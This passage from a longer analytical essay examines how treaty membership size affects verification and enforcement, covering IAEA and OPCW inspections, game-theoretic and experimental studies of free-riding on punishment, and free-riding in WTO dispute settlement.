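The differences come largely from what a violator has to hide. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the stations recorded all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, although North Korea had never signed the treaty. The waves' arrival times at several stations give the location, and radioactive gases can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. A biological weapons laboratory may look much like a vaccine plant. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk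 in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the other members, though far fewer than today, could not prove otherwise.

Chemical inspections are closer to the worked example. In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 inspections at industrial sites, when roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate, an equal rotation would reach each site about once in twenty years, although inspectors go more often to plants that handle more dangerous chemicals. Challenge inspections could make up for these long gaps, since a member can demand one at any location in another member's territory. No member is known to have demanded one since the convention entered into force in 1997. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the substance was, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia.

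The number of members matters more once someone has to convince them that a breach occurred and who was responsible. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but chemical attacks in its civil war continued. An OPCW mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to identify who. A joint body with the United Nations had that mandate until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let OPCW staff identify those responsible. In 2020 the staff attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. Most of the four years between the attacks and the suspension were spent on attribution and on persuading other governments.

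The voting rules therefore affect how much a large membership delays inspections. Governments that abstain cannot block a chemical weapons challenge inspection, because stopping one takes a three-quarters vote against it, but for a test-ban inspection an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A demanding procedure can also protect members from weak accusations. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about American-supported biological laboratories in Ukraine and proposed an investigation. Only China voted with it, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

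### Do more members need more inspectors?

The example of 60 inspections assumes that the budget stays fixed and that every member needs an equal share, but neither has to be true. New members can help pay for an inspectorate, and one inspectorate can monitor all members more cheaply than 190 governments could each monitor the other 189, which would take almost 36,000 separate monitoring arrangements. Many of an inspectorate's costs are also shared across members. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) gives the regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026 as €171.4 million. About 40% of this goes to the three divisions that apply safeguards (the agency's term for its checks) in particular states, and about 46% pays for laboratories, instruments, information analysis, computing and planning, which serve many states.

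The work also depends more on the number of relevant sites than on the number of members. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The average is about 16 verifications per state, but it is a poor guide to any particular state. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 99 states with a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for those with little or no nuclear material. IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* reports that inspectors visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, with an average of a little over two verifications for each.

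The agency's analysts decide where to look by working out how a state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take. They class routes of up to two years as near-term, those of up to five years as medium-term, and anything longer as long-term. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials, such as highly enriched uranium, more often and more intensively. In the earlier example, if only ten of the 190 members had a site worth inspecting, each could get six inspections a year, and the chance of finding a breach would rise from 9.5% to 88%. Restricting the treaty to those ten would not improve detection further. A treaty on AI might benefit in the same way if the relevant data centres were few and easy to find.

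But inspectors can concentrate on the right sites only if they know where those sites are. A state that wants to cheat may build a secret one, possibly in a country that has declared almost nothing. The IAEA may conclude that a state's declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but it draws the broader conclusion that all of the state's material does only if it finds no sign of undeclared material or activities. For 2025 it reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Even small members can leave gaps. In mid-2025, 13 states still had an old version of the small quantities protocol that suspends the agency's right to verify there, so it can draw no conclusion about them. States' capabilities also change, and Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in 2024.

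The inspectorate's funding has not kept up with its workload. It applies safeguards to a record amount of material and number of facilities, but member states rejected an inflation adjustment of 3.8% a year for the agency's 2026–2027 budget. *IAEA's Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions. Technology may save some effort. The agency has authorised software that reviews surveillance images at seven Canadian facilities and greatly reduces the time inspectors spend on them. A large membership makes economies of scale possible, but its members still have to agree to pay for them.

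### When transparency is itself a threat

A state may resist inspections even if it does not plan to cheat. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that information which reassures an adversary can also help it attack. Inspectors who visit military sites to confirm that a weapon is absent may learn where other weapons are, how well the sites are defended, and which sites matter most. An agreement is possible only if some level of transparency would reveal a breach and still leave the inspected state secure. Otherwise, both sides may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. More inspectors or better instruments help only if they reveal more about compliance without also revealing more that an adversary could use in an attack.

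Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons but continued to obstruct UN inspectors, whose work could also expose the regime's security arrangements to the United States. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq, including some sites that inspectors had visited. Iraq had other reasons to be evasive, including its wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons, so the case does not isolate the effect of transparency.

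A large membership can make it riskier for a state to share monitoring information, because the state has to consider what the most hostile member might do with it. An inspectorate can reduce this risk by keeping the details confidential and reporting only its conclusions. The state then has to trust the inspectorate's staff, and the IAEA's safeguards staff came from 95 countries in 2023. The risk is smaller for nuclear test monitoring, because seismic readings reveal little about a country's defences and the monitoring network can share its data with every signatory.

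The dispute over Iran's nuclear sites raises the same difficulty today. After Israel and the United States attacked several of them in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) offered to discuss new inspection arrangements that took account of Iran's security concerns. It also reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency's director general told its board in June that all inspections in the country had stopped in February. By September inspectors had had almost no access for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

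Without access, the IAEA could not determine whether Iran had diverted any uranium. A 2026 resolution of the agency's board treats the long lack of access as itself a question of compliance. This lets members act without first proving a diversion, although they still have to agree on whether Iran's security concerns excuse its refusal. The agency had enough inspectors to visit the sites, and Iran could still have refused them access if the treaty had a hundred fewer members.

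## Why members leave the punishing to others

Even when the members of a treaty have detected a breach and agree on who is responsible, punishing the violator does some harm to the members that punish it. A government that cuts off trade with the violator, for example, also hurts its own exporters and consumers. If the punishment works, every member benefits from the restored agreement, including those that did nothing. Each member therefore wants the violator punished but would prefer that another member do it.

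A member that acts on this preference is a second-order free-rider. In the earlier example of ten states, a state that never joins avoids the cost of 3, as does a member that breaks its promise. A second-order free-rider bears that cost in every round but does nothing when another member stops doing so. This usually breaks no rule. The WTO, for example, may authorise a member to retaliate but does not oblige it to. Some treaties do oblige members to act, such as the UN Charter, which requires all members to carry out the sanctions that the Security Council makes binding.

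### When one punisher is enough

In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a game he called the volunteer's dilemma. Any one of N people can solve a problem for the whole group. Everyone gains b if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. In a treaty, acting would mean punishing a violator, and one punisher would be enough to restore compliance. The members decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

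A member would punish if it expected nobody else to, because b − c is greater than zero, but it would stay out and keep all of b if it expected another member to punish. The game therefore has N stable outcomes, in each of which a different member punishes and the rest rely on it, but the members may have no way of telling which of them should punish. If they are all alike and cannot coordinate, the natural solution is for each to punish with the same probability, p.

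A member will leave its decision to chance only if both choices are worth the same to it. Punishing gives it b − c for certain. Staying out gives it b unless all N − 1 others stay out too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

so that

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that nobody punishes is (1 − p)^N, which equals

(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

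| Members | Each punishes, if c/b = 0.5 | Nobody punishes, if c/b = 0.5 | Each punishes, if c/b = 0.05 | Nobody punishes, if c/b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 95% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% | 28% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 49.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% |

As the group grows, each member becomes much less likely to punish, but more members could do so. The chance that nobody punishes rises but never exceeds c/b, the burden of punishing divided by what each member gains from the punishment. When that ratio is one half, the chance rises from 25% with two members to about 46% with ten, then approaches 50%. It differs by only about eight percentage points between groups of 5 and 190.

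Going from two members to an unlimited number raises the chance that nobody punishes from (c/b)² to c/b, an increase of at most 25 percentage points, reached when c/b is 0.5. If the burden of punishing is small relative to the benefit, somebody will nearly always do it, and if the burden is almost as large as the benefit, even two members will usually both hold back. When c/b is 0.5, going from one interested member to two raises the chance of inaction as much as all later additions combined, because a member that knows it is the only one that could act always does so. A treaty could recreate the situation of a single interested member by naming the member whose turn it is to respond.

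These results assume that N counts only the states that would gain from the punishment and could carry it out, which may be far fewer than the total membership. They also assume that b stays the same as N grows. If members instead shared a fixed benefit, b would shrink as the group grew, and nobody would punish once b fell below c.

The result is worse for large groups if one punisher is too few, for instance because no single economy can hurt the violator enough. Suppose that it takes two, and that a member who punishes alone loses c and achieves nothing. Then everyone staying out is always an equilibrium. A member's punishment makes a difference only if exactly one other member punishes. With c/b at 0.5, two members can both punish in equilibrium, and three can each punish half the time. In a group of four, the chance that exactly one of the other three punishes is at most 44%, which is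 below the 50% needed to make punishing worthwhile. At this c/b, four or more identical members who cannot coordinate will therefore not punish at all. If c/b is below about 0.37, some punishment is possible in a group of any size, but the members could still end up in the equilibrium where nobody punishes.

### When extra members help

The volunteer's dilemma happens once, and everyone in it can always act. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, drop both assumptions. One of their examples is a group of countries that share intelligence about a common threat. In each period, each country's intelligence service has some chance, q, of learning something useful. One report is enough for everyone. Sharing it leaves the informed country worse off by c in that period and each uninformed country better off by u. An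 informed country therefore shares only so that the others will keep sharing when it is uninformed.

If no report arrives in some period, all the countries stop sharing for a while as punishment, even though there may have been nothing to report. The firms in Green and Porter's cartel similarly start price wars even when they know nobody is at fault. A country that withholds information sets off the pause in sharing only if no other country was informed, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(N−1). This probability falls as the group grows, so a country in a larger group is less likely to be punished for withholding. But it would also lose more if sharing stopped, because somebody in a larger group is more likely to have the information it needs later.

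Suppose that each country has a 20% chance of learning something, that sharing costs 2, that an uninformed country gains 10, and that sharing never resumes after a breakdown. Two countries cannot sustain cooperation, however patient they are. Three can if they value the next period at 78% or more of the present one. This threshold falls to 64% for five countries, which is about the easiest group size for cooperation, then rises to 75% for ten and 96% for twenty.

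This pattern does not hold for every set of values. Wang and Zudenkova show that if sharing is a small enough burden, every additional member makes cooperation harder. In the intelligence example, this can happen only if each country is informed more than half the time.

The model describes contributions to a public good, and the only punishment in it is that everyone stops contributing. Treaty enforcement may still work similarly, because governments cannot always punish. One may depend on the violator for gas, and another may be weeks from an election. A very small group might have no member able to punish, while in a very large one each member could hold back, assuming that its absence would make no difference.

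### Do people punish less in larger groups?

In both models, members punish or contribute only when they gain from it. People in laboratory experiments often pay to punish free-riders even when they cannot gain from it, so their behaviour in larger groups is an open question that theory alone cannot settle.

Carpenter (2006), in *Punishing free-riders*, compared groups of five and ten in an experiment with 735 students. In each of ten rounds, everyone received 20 francs of experimental money and chose how much to put into a common pool, where each franc paid every member either 0.375 or 0.75 francs. The players then saw what the others had contributed and could assign each other punishment points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 franc, rising to 30 francs for ten points. Carpenter reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody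 could gain later by frightening a free-rider into contributing.

Carpenter estimated that, for the same amount of observed free-riding, participants in groups of ten spent about 2.5 francs less on punishment in each round than those in groups of five. This is a large difference, since the average was only 2.81. Carpenter compares it to the bystander effect, the finding in psychology that people are less likely to help a stranger when others who could help are present. Contributions were nevertheless significantly higher in the larger groups. A free-rider there had up to nine possible punishers instead of four, which made up for most of the drop in individual punishment. A player who contributed a given amount still received about one point less punishment in a group of ten than in a group of five.

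The economist Marco Casari pointed out that money spent on punishment also did more damage in the larger groups, because each punishment point removed a percentage of the target's earnings. If a free-rider's partners all contribute everything and the return is 0.375, the free-rider earns 50 francs in a group of five, and the first franc spent on punishment removes 5. In a group of ten, the free-rider earns 87.5 francs, and the same franc removes 8.75. Other experiments have found that people punish more when each franc spent removes more, so Carpenter's larger groups might have punished less if a franc had removed the same amount in every group.

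Carpenter also varied how many of the others each player could monitor and punish. Contributions were almost as high when players could punish half of their group as when they could punish everyone. When each could punish only one other person, contributions were no higher than without any punishment, and free-riders responded less to being punished. A new treaty member that cannot observe what the others do would therefore add little to enforcement, even if it were willing to punish.

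A later experiment at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, with 560 students, compared groups of 4 with much larger groups of 40. It kept the price of punishment constant, so one token spent on punishment always removed three. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the groups of 4, each token put in the common pool paid every member 0.4 tokens. In half of the groups of 40, every member also received 0.4, so a contribution created ten times as much in total. In the other half, every member received only 0.04, so the total was the same as in a group of 4 but shared among ten times as many people.

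When each member's return stayed at 0.4, people in the groups of 40 spent about 30 tokens each on punishment over ten rounds, compared with about 8 in the groups of 4. This is the opposite of what we would expect from second-order free-riding. Yet punishment raised contributions by about the same amount in both group sizes, 9 to 11 tokens out of 20 by the last round. The extra spending achieved little because the punishers could not coordinate, so several of them might fine the same person while another free-rider escaped.

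Where the return was only 0.04, people spent about 9 tokens each on punishment, about as much as in the groups of 4, but by the last round punishment raised contributions by only about 3 tokens. In a given round, about 41% of the lowest contributors were punished, compared with 64% in the groups of 4. Size weakened enforcement when it diluted each member's stake in the outcome. An extra member of a treaty on the ozone layer does not reduce what the others have to lose, so the more encouraging result may apply there. The comparison rests on only six groups of 40 in each condition.

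In that experiment, the number of possible free-riders grew along with the number of possible punishers. A treaty may instead have one violator and a growing number of onlookers. Kamei (2018) studied a situation closer to this in *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement*, with 144 students at the University of York. Two players played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could keep 10 points or send them to the other, who would receive 30. One, two, four or ten others then decided separately how much to punish each player. Each point they spent on punishment took 3 points from the target. The punishers had no stake in the game, so a purely selfish one would have spent nothing. Every student made decisions for all four group sizes before learning which role they would have.

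| Number of punishers | Points each spent on a player who exploited a cooperator | Total points | Share of players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 48% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 53% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 27.2 | 71% |

Each student punished about a third less on average with ten punishers than with one, a statistically significant but modest drop. The share of students who punished at all stayed between 56% and 61%. Total punishment therefore rose steeply with the number of punishers. With one punisher, exploiting a cooperator still earned slightly more on average than cooperating. With four, it earned far less, and with ten, the average penalty was larger than everything the exploiter had earned. A few students also punished cooperators, and with ten punishers this took away about half of what two cooperating players would otherwise have kept.

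Kamei then asked another 48 students, in groups with ten punishers, how much they expected the others to punish. Students who expected more punishment from others also punished more, almost point for point. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a member that expects others to act has less reason to act. These students seem to have wanted to do their share, although some may have assumed that others would punish as much as they did.

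In a third experiment, the ten punishers voted on how much each of them would spend, and the median vote applied to all. None of the four groups punished cooperators. Three groups settled on having each punisher spend one or two points against an exploiter, which was enough to make exploitation unprofitable. Evidently, having too many punishers act separately can be a problem, as can having too few, and a vote may help with both.

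### Punishing those who do not punish

A group could also try to penalize members who leave the punishing to others. Robert Axelrod explored this in 1986 with a computer simulation of 20 players, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe and repeat in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. When a player defected, it gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. Anyone who saw the defection could punish it, in which case the punisher lost 2 points and the defector lost 9. Each player had a level of boldness (how great a risk of being seen it would accept) and a level of vengefulness (how likely it was to punish). After every four rounds, the strategies of the most successful players spread and those of the least successful disappeared, with occasional random changes.

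Punishment eventually collapsed in this game, because it benefited everyone but left the vengeful players who carried it out worse off. Axelrod then added a rule he called a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone who saw a defection and let it pass. He concluded that metanorms could prevent defection if the population started out with favourable enough levels of boldness and vengefulness.

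Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation for much longer than had been feasible in 1986. With Axelrod's parameter values, metanorms failed to prevent defection most of the time. The starting point also stopped mattering, because random changes can eventually move the population from any state to any other. Small changes to arbitrary details of the model could reverse the results. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod's findings. The simulation is therefore a weak basis for expecting metanorms to solve a treaty's enforcement problem.

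Punishing a member for failing to punish a violator also burdens whoever does it and benefits everyone, so each member has a reason to leave that to others too. Someone would then have to punish those who left it to others, and so on without end. Axelrod's simulation avoided this regress by using the same level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment, so a player who readily punished defectors also readily punished onlookers. A government, however, can easily sanction a violator and then decide not to punish an ally that kept trading with the violator.

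### Paying for punishment in advance

Also in 1986, the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi tested a different arrangement, in which members pay into a shared punishment fund. Participants in groups of four could contribute to a common good and, separately, to a fund used to fine the lowest contributor. Yamagishi reasoned that people who do not trust others enough to contribute may still be willing to pay for a system that makes the others contribute. The less trusting participants were indeed more willing to support the fund. But a punishment fund is also a public good, so members can leave it to others to finance.

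Two later experiments tested whether the fund should therefore penalise those who don't pay into it. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) divided 238 students in Vienna into 18 groups of 12 to 14, which stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, players joined one of several games or sat out. In every game, a player could give up 1 unit of money, which the experimenters tripled and shared among the others in that game. One game had no punishment. In another, contributors could pay half a unit afterwards to fine a free-rider 1 unit. In a third, players could pay half a unit into a punishment fund beforehand, and each player who did so added 1 unit to the fine on every free-rider.

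In nine of the groups, the fund fined only players who gave nothing to the others. None of these groups settled on the game with the fund, and players who joined that game paid into the fund in 54 of 1,149 decisions. In the other nine groups, the fund also fined players who contributed to the others but not to the fund. Six of these groups settled on the game with the fund, and players who joined it paid into the fund in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions. Across all the games, players contributed to the others in 88% of decisions in these nine groups and 49% in the first nine.

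Three groups in each half of the experiment settled on individual punishment, although only about one decision in ten in that game was to contribute and be ready to punish. In the nine groups with the stricter fund, these few punishers were enough to keep free-riding in the game down to 16%, but they earned significantly less than players who contributed and left the punishing to them.

A fund makes second-order free-riders visible before any breach occurs. While everyone complies, nobody can tell which members would punish a breach, but a member that has not paid its share into the fund stands out. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues argue in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* that a fund also ends the regress of punishing non-punishers sooner, because an authority that already fines free-riders can, at little extra cost, fine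 those who do not pay for it.

Hilbe and colleagues tested such an authority with 125 students in Kiel, in groups of five. Players decided whether to contribute to a common pool and whether to pay a tax that supported the authority. When the authority punished only those who did not contribute, 61.4% of players cooperated. When it also punished those who did not pay the tax, 96.5% cooperated, and average earnings rose from €0.63 to €0.86 a round.

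All the players had tried both systems before choosing between them for the last 15 rounds. Fifteen groups chose by a single binding majority vote, and 12 of them picked the stricter system. In the other ten groups, each player could switch systems every round, and only two of these groups had at least half of their players start in the stricter one. The stricter system's share of choices rose from about 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five. The delay cost these players money. Their earnings over the 15 rounds averaged €0.64, compared with €0.86 in the groups that had voted.

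States negotiating a new treaty are mostly like the players who could switch, because each decides for itself whether to join and a majority cannot tax those that refuse. Members of an existing organisation can be more like the groups that voted. For example, a two-thirds majority of the UN General Assembly can approve a budget that all members have to help pay for.

In both experiments, a computer collected the fines. States would need another way to penalise a member that didn't pay, and the regress could start again with that penalty. It need not do so if the other members lose nothing by imposing the penalty. Under the UN Charter, for example, a member that falls about two years behind with its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, and the other members give up nothing. In 1999 the United States, which had withheld part of its dues for years, was close to losing its vote and paid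 enough to keep it. Those dues fund the UN's work in general, though. Economic sanctions directly cost the countries that impose them, and no common fund normally covers the loss.

### From student groups to states

Experimenters can change the size of a group, or the rules of a fund, while keeping everything else the same. Evidence from treaties is harder to interpret because treaties with many members also differ from those with few in what they regulate and how much they demand. The experiments can therefore show that increasing a group's size does not necessarily reduce punishment, and that second-order free-riding can be too weak to matter even among people with no stake in the outcome.

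It is less clear that governments punish for the same reasons. People who pay to fine a stranger are often angry or feel that they ought to do their part. Government officials may feel the same way, but they also have to consider the finance ministry and industries that would lose sales. The sums in the experiments are also far smaller. Kamei's students earned about £8.44 on average, and someone who might spend a pound on principle may not support a policy that eliminates thousands of jobs. In this respect, the experiments probably make punishment look easier than it is for governments.

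The rules of the experiments also protected punishers from retaliation. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left it out, and mention other experiments in which it led to damaging feuds. The free-riders in Kamei's and Carpenter's experiments could not identify who had punished them and strike back later. A large state facing sanctions can do so, and may target the weakest member of the coalition. The participants in these experiments all had the same power to punish, so the results provide little evidence about whether small states would dare to punish a large one.

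Other differences probably make punishment easier for states. Most of these students could not talk to each other and had to decide at the same moment, which makes the volunteer's dilemma and the wasted fines in Hangzhou hard to avoid. Governments can negotiate for weeks over who will do what, and can make their sanctions conditional on those of others. They also know each other and meet repeatedly, so a government that always leaves punishment to its allies may get less help from them when it is the victim. Carpenter's design ruled this out by reshuffling anonymous groups every round.

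The largest experimental groups had only 40 members. In an agreement among 190 states, a member might need a lot of diplomacy just to find out which of the others were willing to act.

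## Free-riding on enforcement in trade disputes and economic sanctions

The WTO's records of trade complaints show how governments behave when each could leave enforcement to another. The WTO has no prosecutor, so a measure that breaks its rules can stay in place until some member objects. That member first asks the offender for consultations. If these fail, it can ask for a panel of experts to rule on the case. If the offender loses and still doesn't comply, the WTO can authorise the complainant to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

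### Who pays for a complaint and who benefits

The average WTO complaint costs a few million dollars in legal fees and antagonises a trading partner, according to *Free-Riding on Enforcement in the WTO* (Johns and Pelc, 2017). Japan's foreign ministry has regularly stopped the trade ministry from filing complaints against China for fear of worsening other disputes. Even the United States cannot pursue every case. Its trade representative's office spent about $45 million a year between 2002 and 2015, and that had to cover trade negotiations as well as litigation.

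Much of the benefit of a trade dispute goes to countries that paid nothing toward it. Under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule, a government that grants a trade concession to one member must grant it to all. If Korea persuades the United States to drop an illegal tariff on steel, Brazilian steelmakers should benefit too, so Korea has paid for a public good.

But some measures harm only one country. In 1998 the United States turned back Canadian trucks carrying cattle and pigs. Only Canada stood to gain from a complaint, and it filed one after 15 days. American corn subsidies, by contrast, lowered the world price and so hurt corn growers in many countries. Canada challenged those subsidies 4,025 days after the 1996 farm law behind them took effect. Free-riding can't account for all of this delay, because a "peace clause" in the WTO's agriculture agreement protected many farm subsidies from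 challenge until the end of 2003. Still, Canada and the other corn-growing countries waited another three years after the clause expired.

### A model of waiting for someone else to file

Johns and Pelc model the decision to file a dispute as a waiting game. A new trade measure harms n countries. In each period, every government learns how much pressure it faces at home to act on the measure, which changes from period to period. A government that does not file suffers a political loss equal to the pressure multiplied by the trade it has at stake. Once any government files, the game ends and all of them share the benefits of resolving the case. The filer pays the litigation cost and receives some extra private benefit. Each government therefore files only when the pressure on it exceeds a cutoff.

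To isolate the effect of spreading the harm, Johns and Pelc keep the total harm fixed and divide it equally among the n countries. As n grows, each country has less at stake, so its cutoff rises and it files less often. The effect on whether anyone files is less clear, because there are also more countries that could file.

The calculation is easy when governments give almost no weight to the future and every level of pressure up to some maximum is equally likely. Let x be the litigation cost as a share of the greatest loss a single country could suffer from waiting if it bore all the harm itself. Each of the n countries then fails to file with probability nx, and the chance that none files is (nx)ⁿ.

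| Countries sharing the harm | Each files, x = 0.1 | Someone files, x = 0.1 | Each files, x = 0.3 | Someone files, x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 70% | 97% | 10% | 27% |
| 4 | 60% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 20% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

When litigation is cheap, a complaint becomes more likely as a few more countries share the harm, then less likely as the number keeps growing. When litigation is expensive, each additional country makes a complaint less likely, and with four countries, none ever has enough at stake to file.

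In this special case, though, each government ignores what the others might do and files if its own loss this period exceeds the cost of filing. The decline therefore comes entirely from the smaller stakes. Governments that care about the future have a further reason not to file, since another country may do it for them.

Johns and Pelc also consider what happens if each country's stake stays the same as n grows, so that the total harm grows too. Each government is still tempted to wait for another to file, but the chance that at least one does goes up. In the special case, if each country would file 70% of the time, the chance of a complaint is 91% with two countries and 97% with three. The model therefore gives reason to expect less enforcement when a large membership spreads the harm thinly, but not when each member has as much to lose as before. The results of the Hangzhou experiment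 with groups of 40 were consistent with this.

The model also predicts which cases governments will bring. A government that could wait for another to file will file only if it has a strong case. Complaints about measures that harm many countries should therefore be filed later but succeed more often.

### What 360 disputes show

Johns and Pelc tested both predictions on 360 WTO disputes from 1995 to 2013. They knew when each disputed measure took effect and when the complaint was filed. They classed a measure as global if it applied to every foreign exporter of a product, as a labelling rule might, and as partial if it singled out some countries. Most antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a government considers unfairly cheap, are partial. The disputes were split almost evenly between the two types.

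Members challenged partial measures an average of 779 days after they took effect, and global measures after 1,034 days. After allowing for each country's experience with litigation and the year of the dispute, Johns and Pelc found that a given country challenged global measures at a 39% lower rate than partial ones. Complaints also came later when more countries exported the product, a number that ranged from 1 to 128, and when the trade was divided more equally among them, as measured by the Herfindahl index.

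The 39% figure describes how quickly an individual country files, but how quickly any country files matters more for enforcement. Johns and Pelc's estimates for whole disputes imply that global measures were challenged at a 40% to 48% lower rate. Doubling the number of affected countries lowered the rate by only about 15%. An individual country filed sooner when it had more trade at stake, and later when the rest of the world had more. For whole disputes, however, the total trade at stake made no consistent difference, so the data do not show that larger violations went unchallenged for longer.

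The evidence also gives some support to the second prediction. Complainants won outright, which Johns and Pelc define as winning at least 90% of their claims, in 32% of cases about partial measures and 58% of cases about global ones. After adjusting for other differences between the cases and for the roughly half of all disputes that never reach a ruling, they estimate the probability of an outright win at 13.2% for partial measures and 23.7% for global ones, a difference that is only marginally significant. Governments also waited longer to challenge global measures, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that panels simply favour complainants who speak for many countries. If governments had expected such favour, they should have challenged global measures sooner.

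Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Exporters named in an antidumping order know about it at once, while the harm from a new safety standard may take years to show up in sales. Johns and Pelc partly answer this objection by comparing disputes within the same area of law, and the pattern remains among antidumping and related cases alone. Success rates might differ because antidumping complaints often contain many technical claims, which would make it hard to win 90% of them.

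The data also include only measures that some member eventually challenged. Nobody has a list of all the illegal measures that governments have left unchallenged. If measures that harm many countries are also the most likely never to be challenged, these figures understate the effect of spreading the harm.

Governments could avoid the problem by sharing the work, but they rarely do. More than 90% of the disputes affected several countries, but fewer than 10% had several complainants. In 1994 the United States asked the European Union to help it press China on intellectual property. The EU refused, the United States reached an agreement alone the following year, and EU negotiators then hurried to China to secure the same protection. Companies have sometimes organised joint action by governments. Nike, which had over 35% of the world market for athletic shoes, pushed both the EU and the United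 States to challenge Argentina's restrictions on footwear, and its competitors Reebok and Adidas benefited without contributing. Nike's role made the shoe industry what Olson calls a privileged group.

A government that wants to protect an industry can exploit this free-riding by choosing a measure that hurts many countries a little instead of one country a lot. Johns and Pelc suggest this may be one reason governments have turned to product standards as a form of protection.

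### Why affected countries stay out

A country that doesn't act may be free-riding, but it may also be afraid or too weak to make a difference. Bown tried to tell these reasons apart in *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2005). He examined 54 disputes from 1995 to 2000 and used trade data to identify 865 instances in which a disputed measure harmed a country's exports. The harmed country was a complainant in 89 of these. In another 65 it joined as a third party, which can make arguments to the panel but does not bring the case. In the remaining 711, or 82%, it did nothing.

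Countries with more exports at stake were more likely to become complainants. So were countries that bought a larger share of the offender's exports and could therefore retaliate effectively. For an otherwise average country, buying an extra 10 percentage points of the offender's exports roughly doubled the baseline 2.7% chance of becoming a complainant, while greater dependence on the offender's foreign aid roughly halved that baseline. Membership in the same free trade area also made a complaint less likely. When a measure harmed their exports, the United States stayed out in only 4 of 29 instances and South Africa in all 19.

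New members therefore differ widely in how much they add to enforcement. A poor country that depends on the offender's aid may suffer real harm and still be very unlikely to complain. Bown's results cover only disputes that countries had already started, but he expects the same weaknesses to discourage countries from starting disputes.

Governments that wait for another country to bring a case can also lose out. When Korea challenged American restrictions on steel pipe, the governments of South Africa, Turkey and Venezuela stayed out, although their exporters also stood to gain. The United States settled by letting in more pipe from Korea alone. The most-favoured-nation rule should prevent such deals, but members often keep their settlements private, which makes the rule hard to enforce.

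Joining as a third party costs almost nothing, so the expense cannot explain why so few countries do it. The average dispute has just under four third parties, though the trade at stake would suggest more than 14. In an earlier paper, *Fear of Crowds in WTO Disputes*, Johns and Pelc (2013) argue that countries stay away because too many others may join. Third parties can share in a private settlement. When Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies, the United States kept the subsidies and agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers. Brazil later said that some of the money would go to developing countries, the first of which was expected to be Paraguay, a third party in the case. But each additional third party makes a private settlement harder to reach, and so makes joining less attractive.

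If the talks fail, the case goes to a public ruling, which can help countries that took no part. After the United States won a case against Japan's restrictions on imported apples, New Zealand's apple exports to Japan rose from almost nothing in 2005 to nearly 22 tonnes in 2008. When many countries join a dispute, they may therefore do worse themselves while the countries that stay out benefit.

### WTO dispute settlement in 2026

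A complainant can win a WTO dispute and still be left with a ruling that has no legal effect, because the losing government can appeal to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members, which requires consensus. Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, counted 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States. In February 2026, the United States appealed another ruling, on its clean energy tax credits, at the same meeting where it again blocked new appointments (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States again refused (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute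 panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

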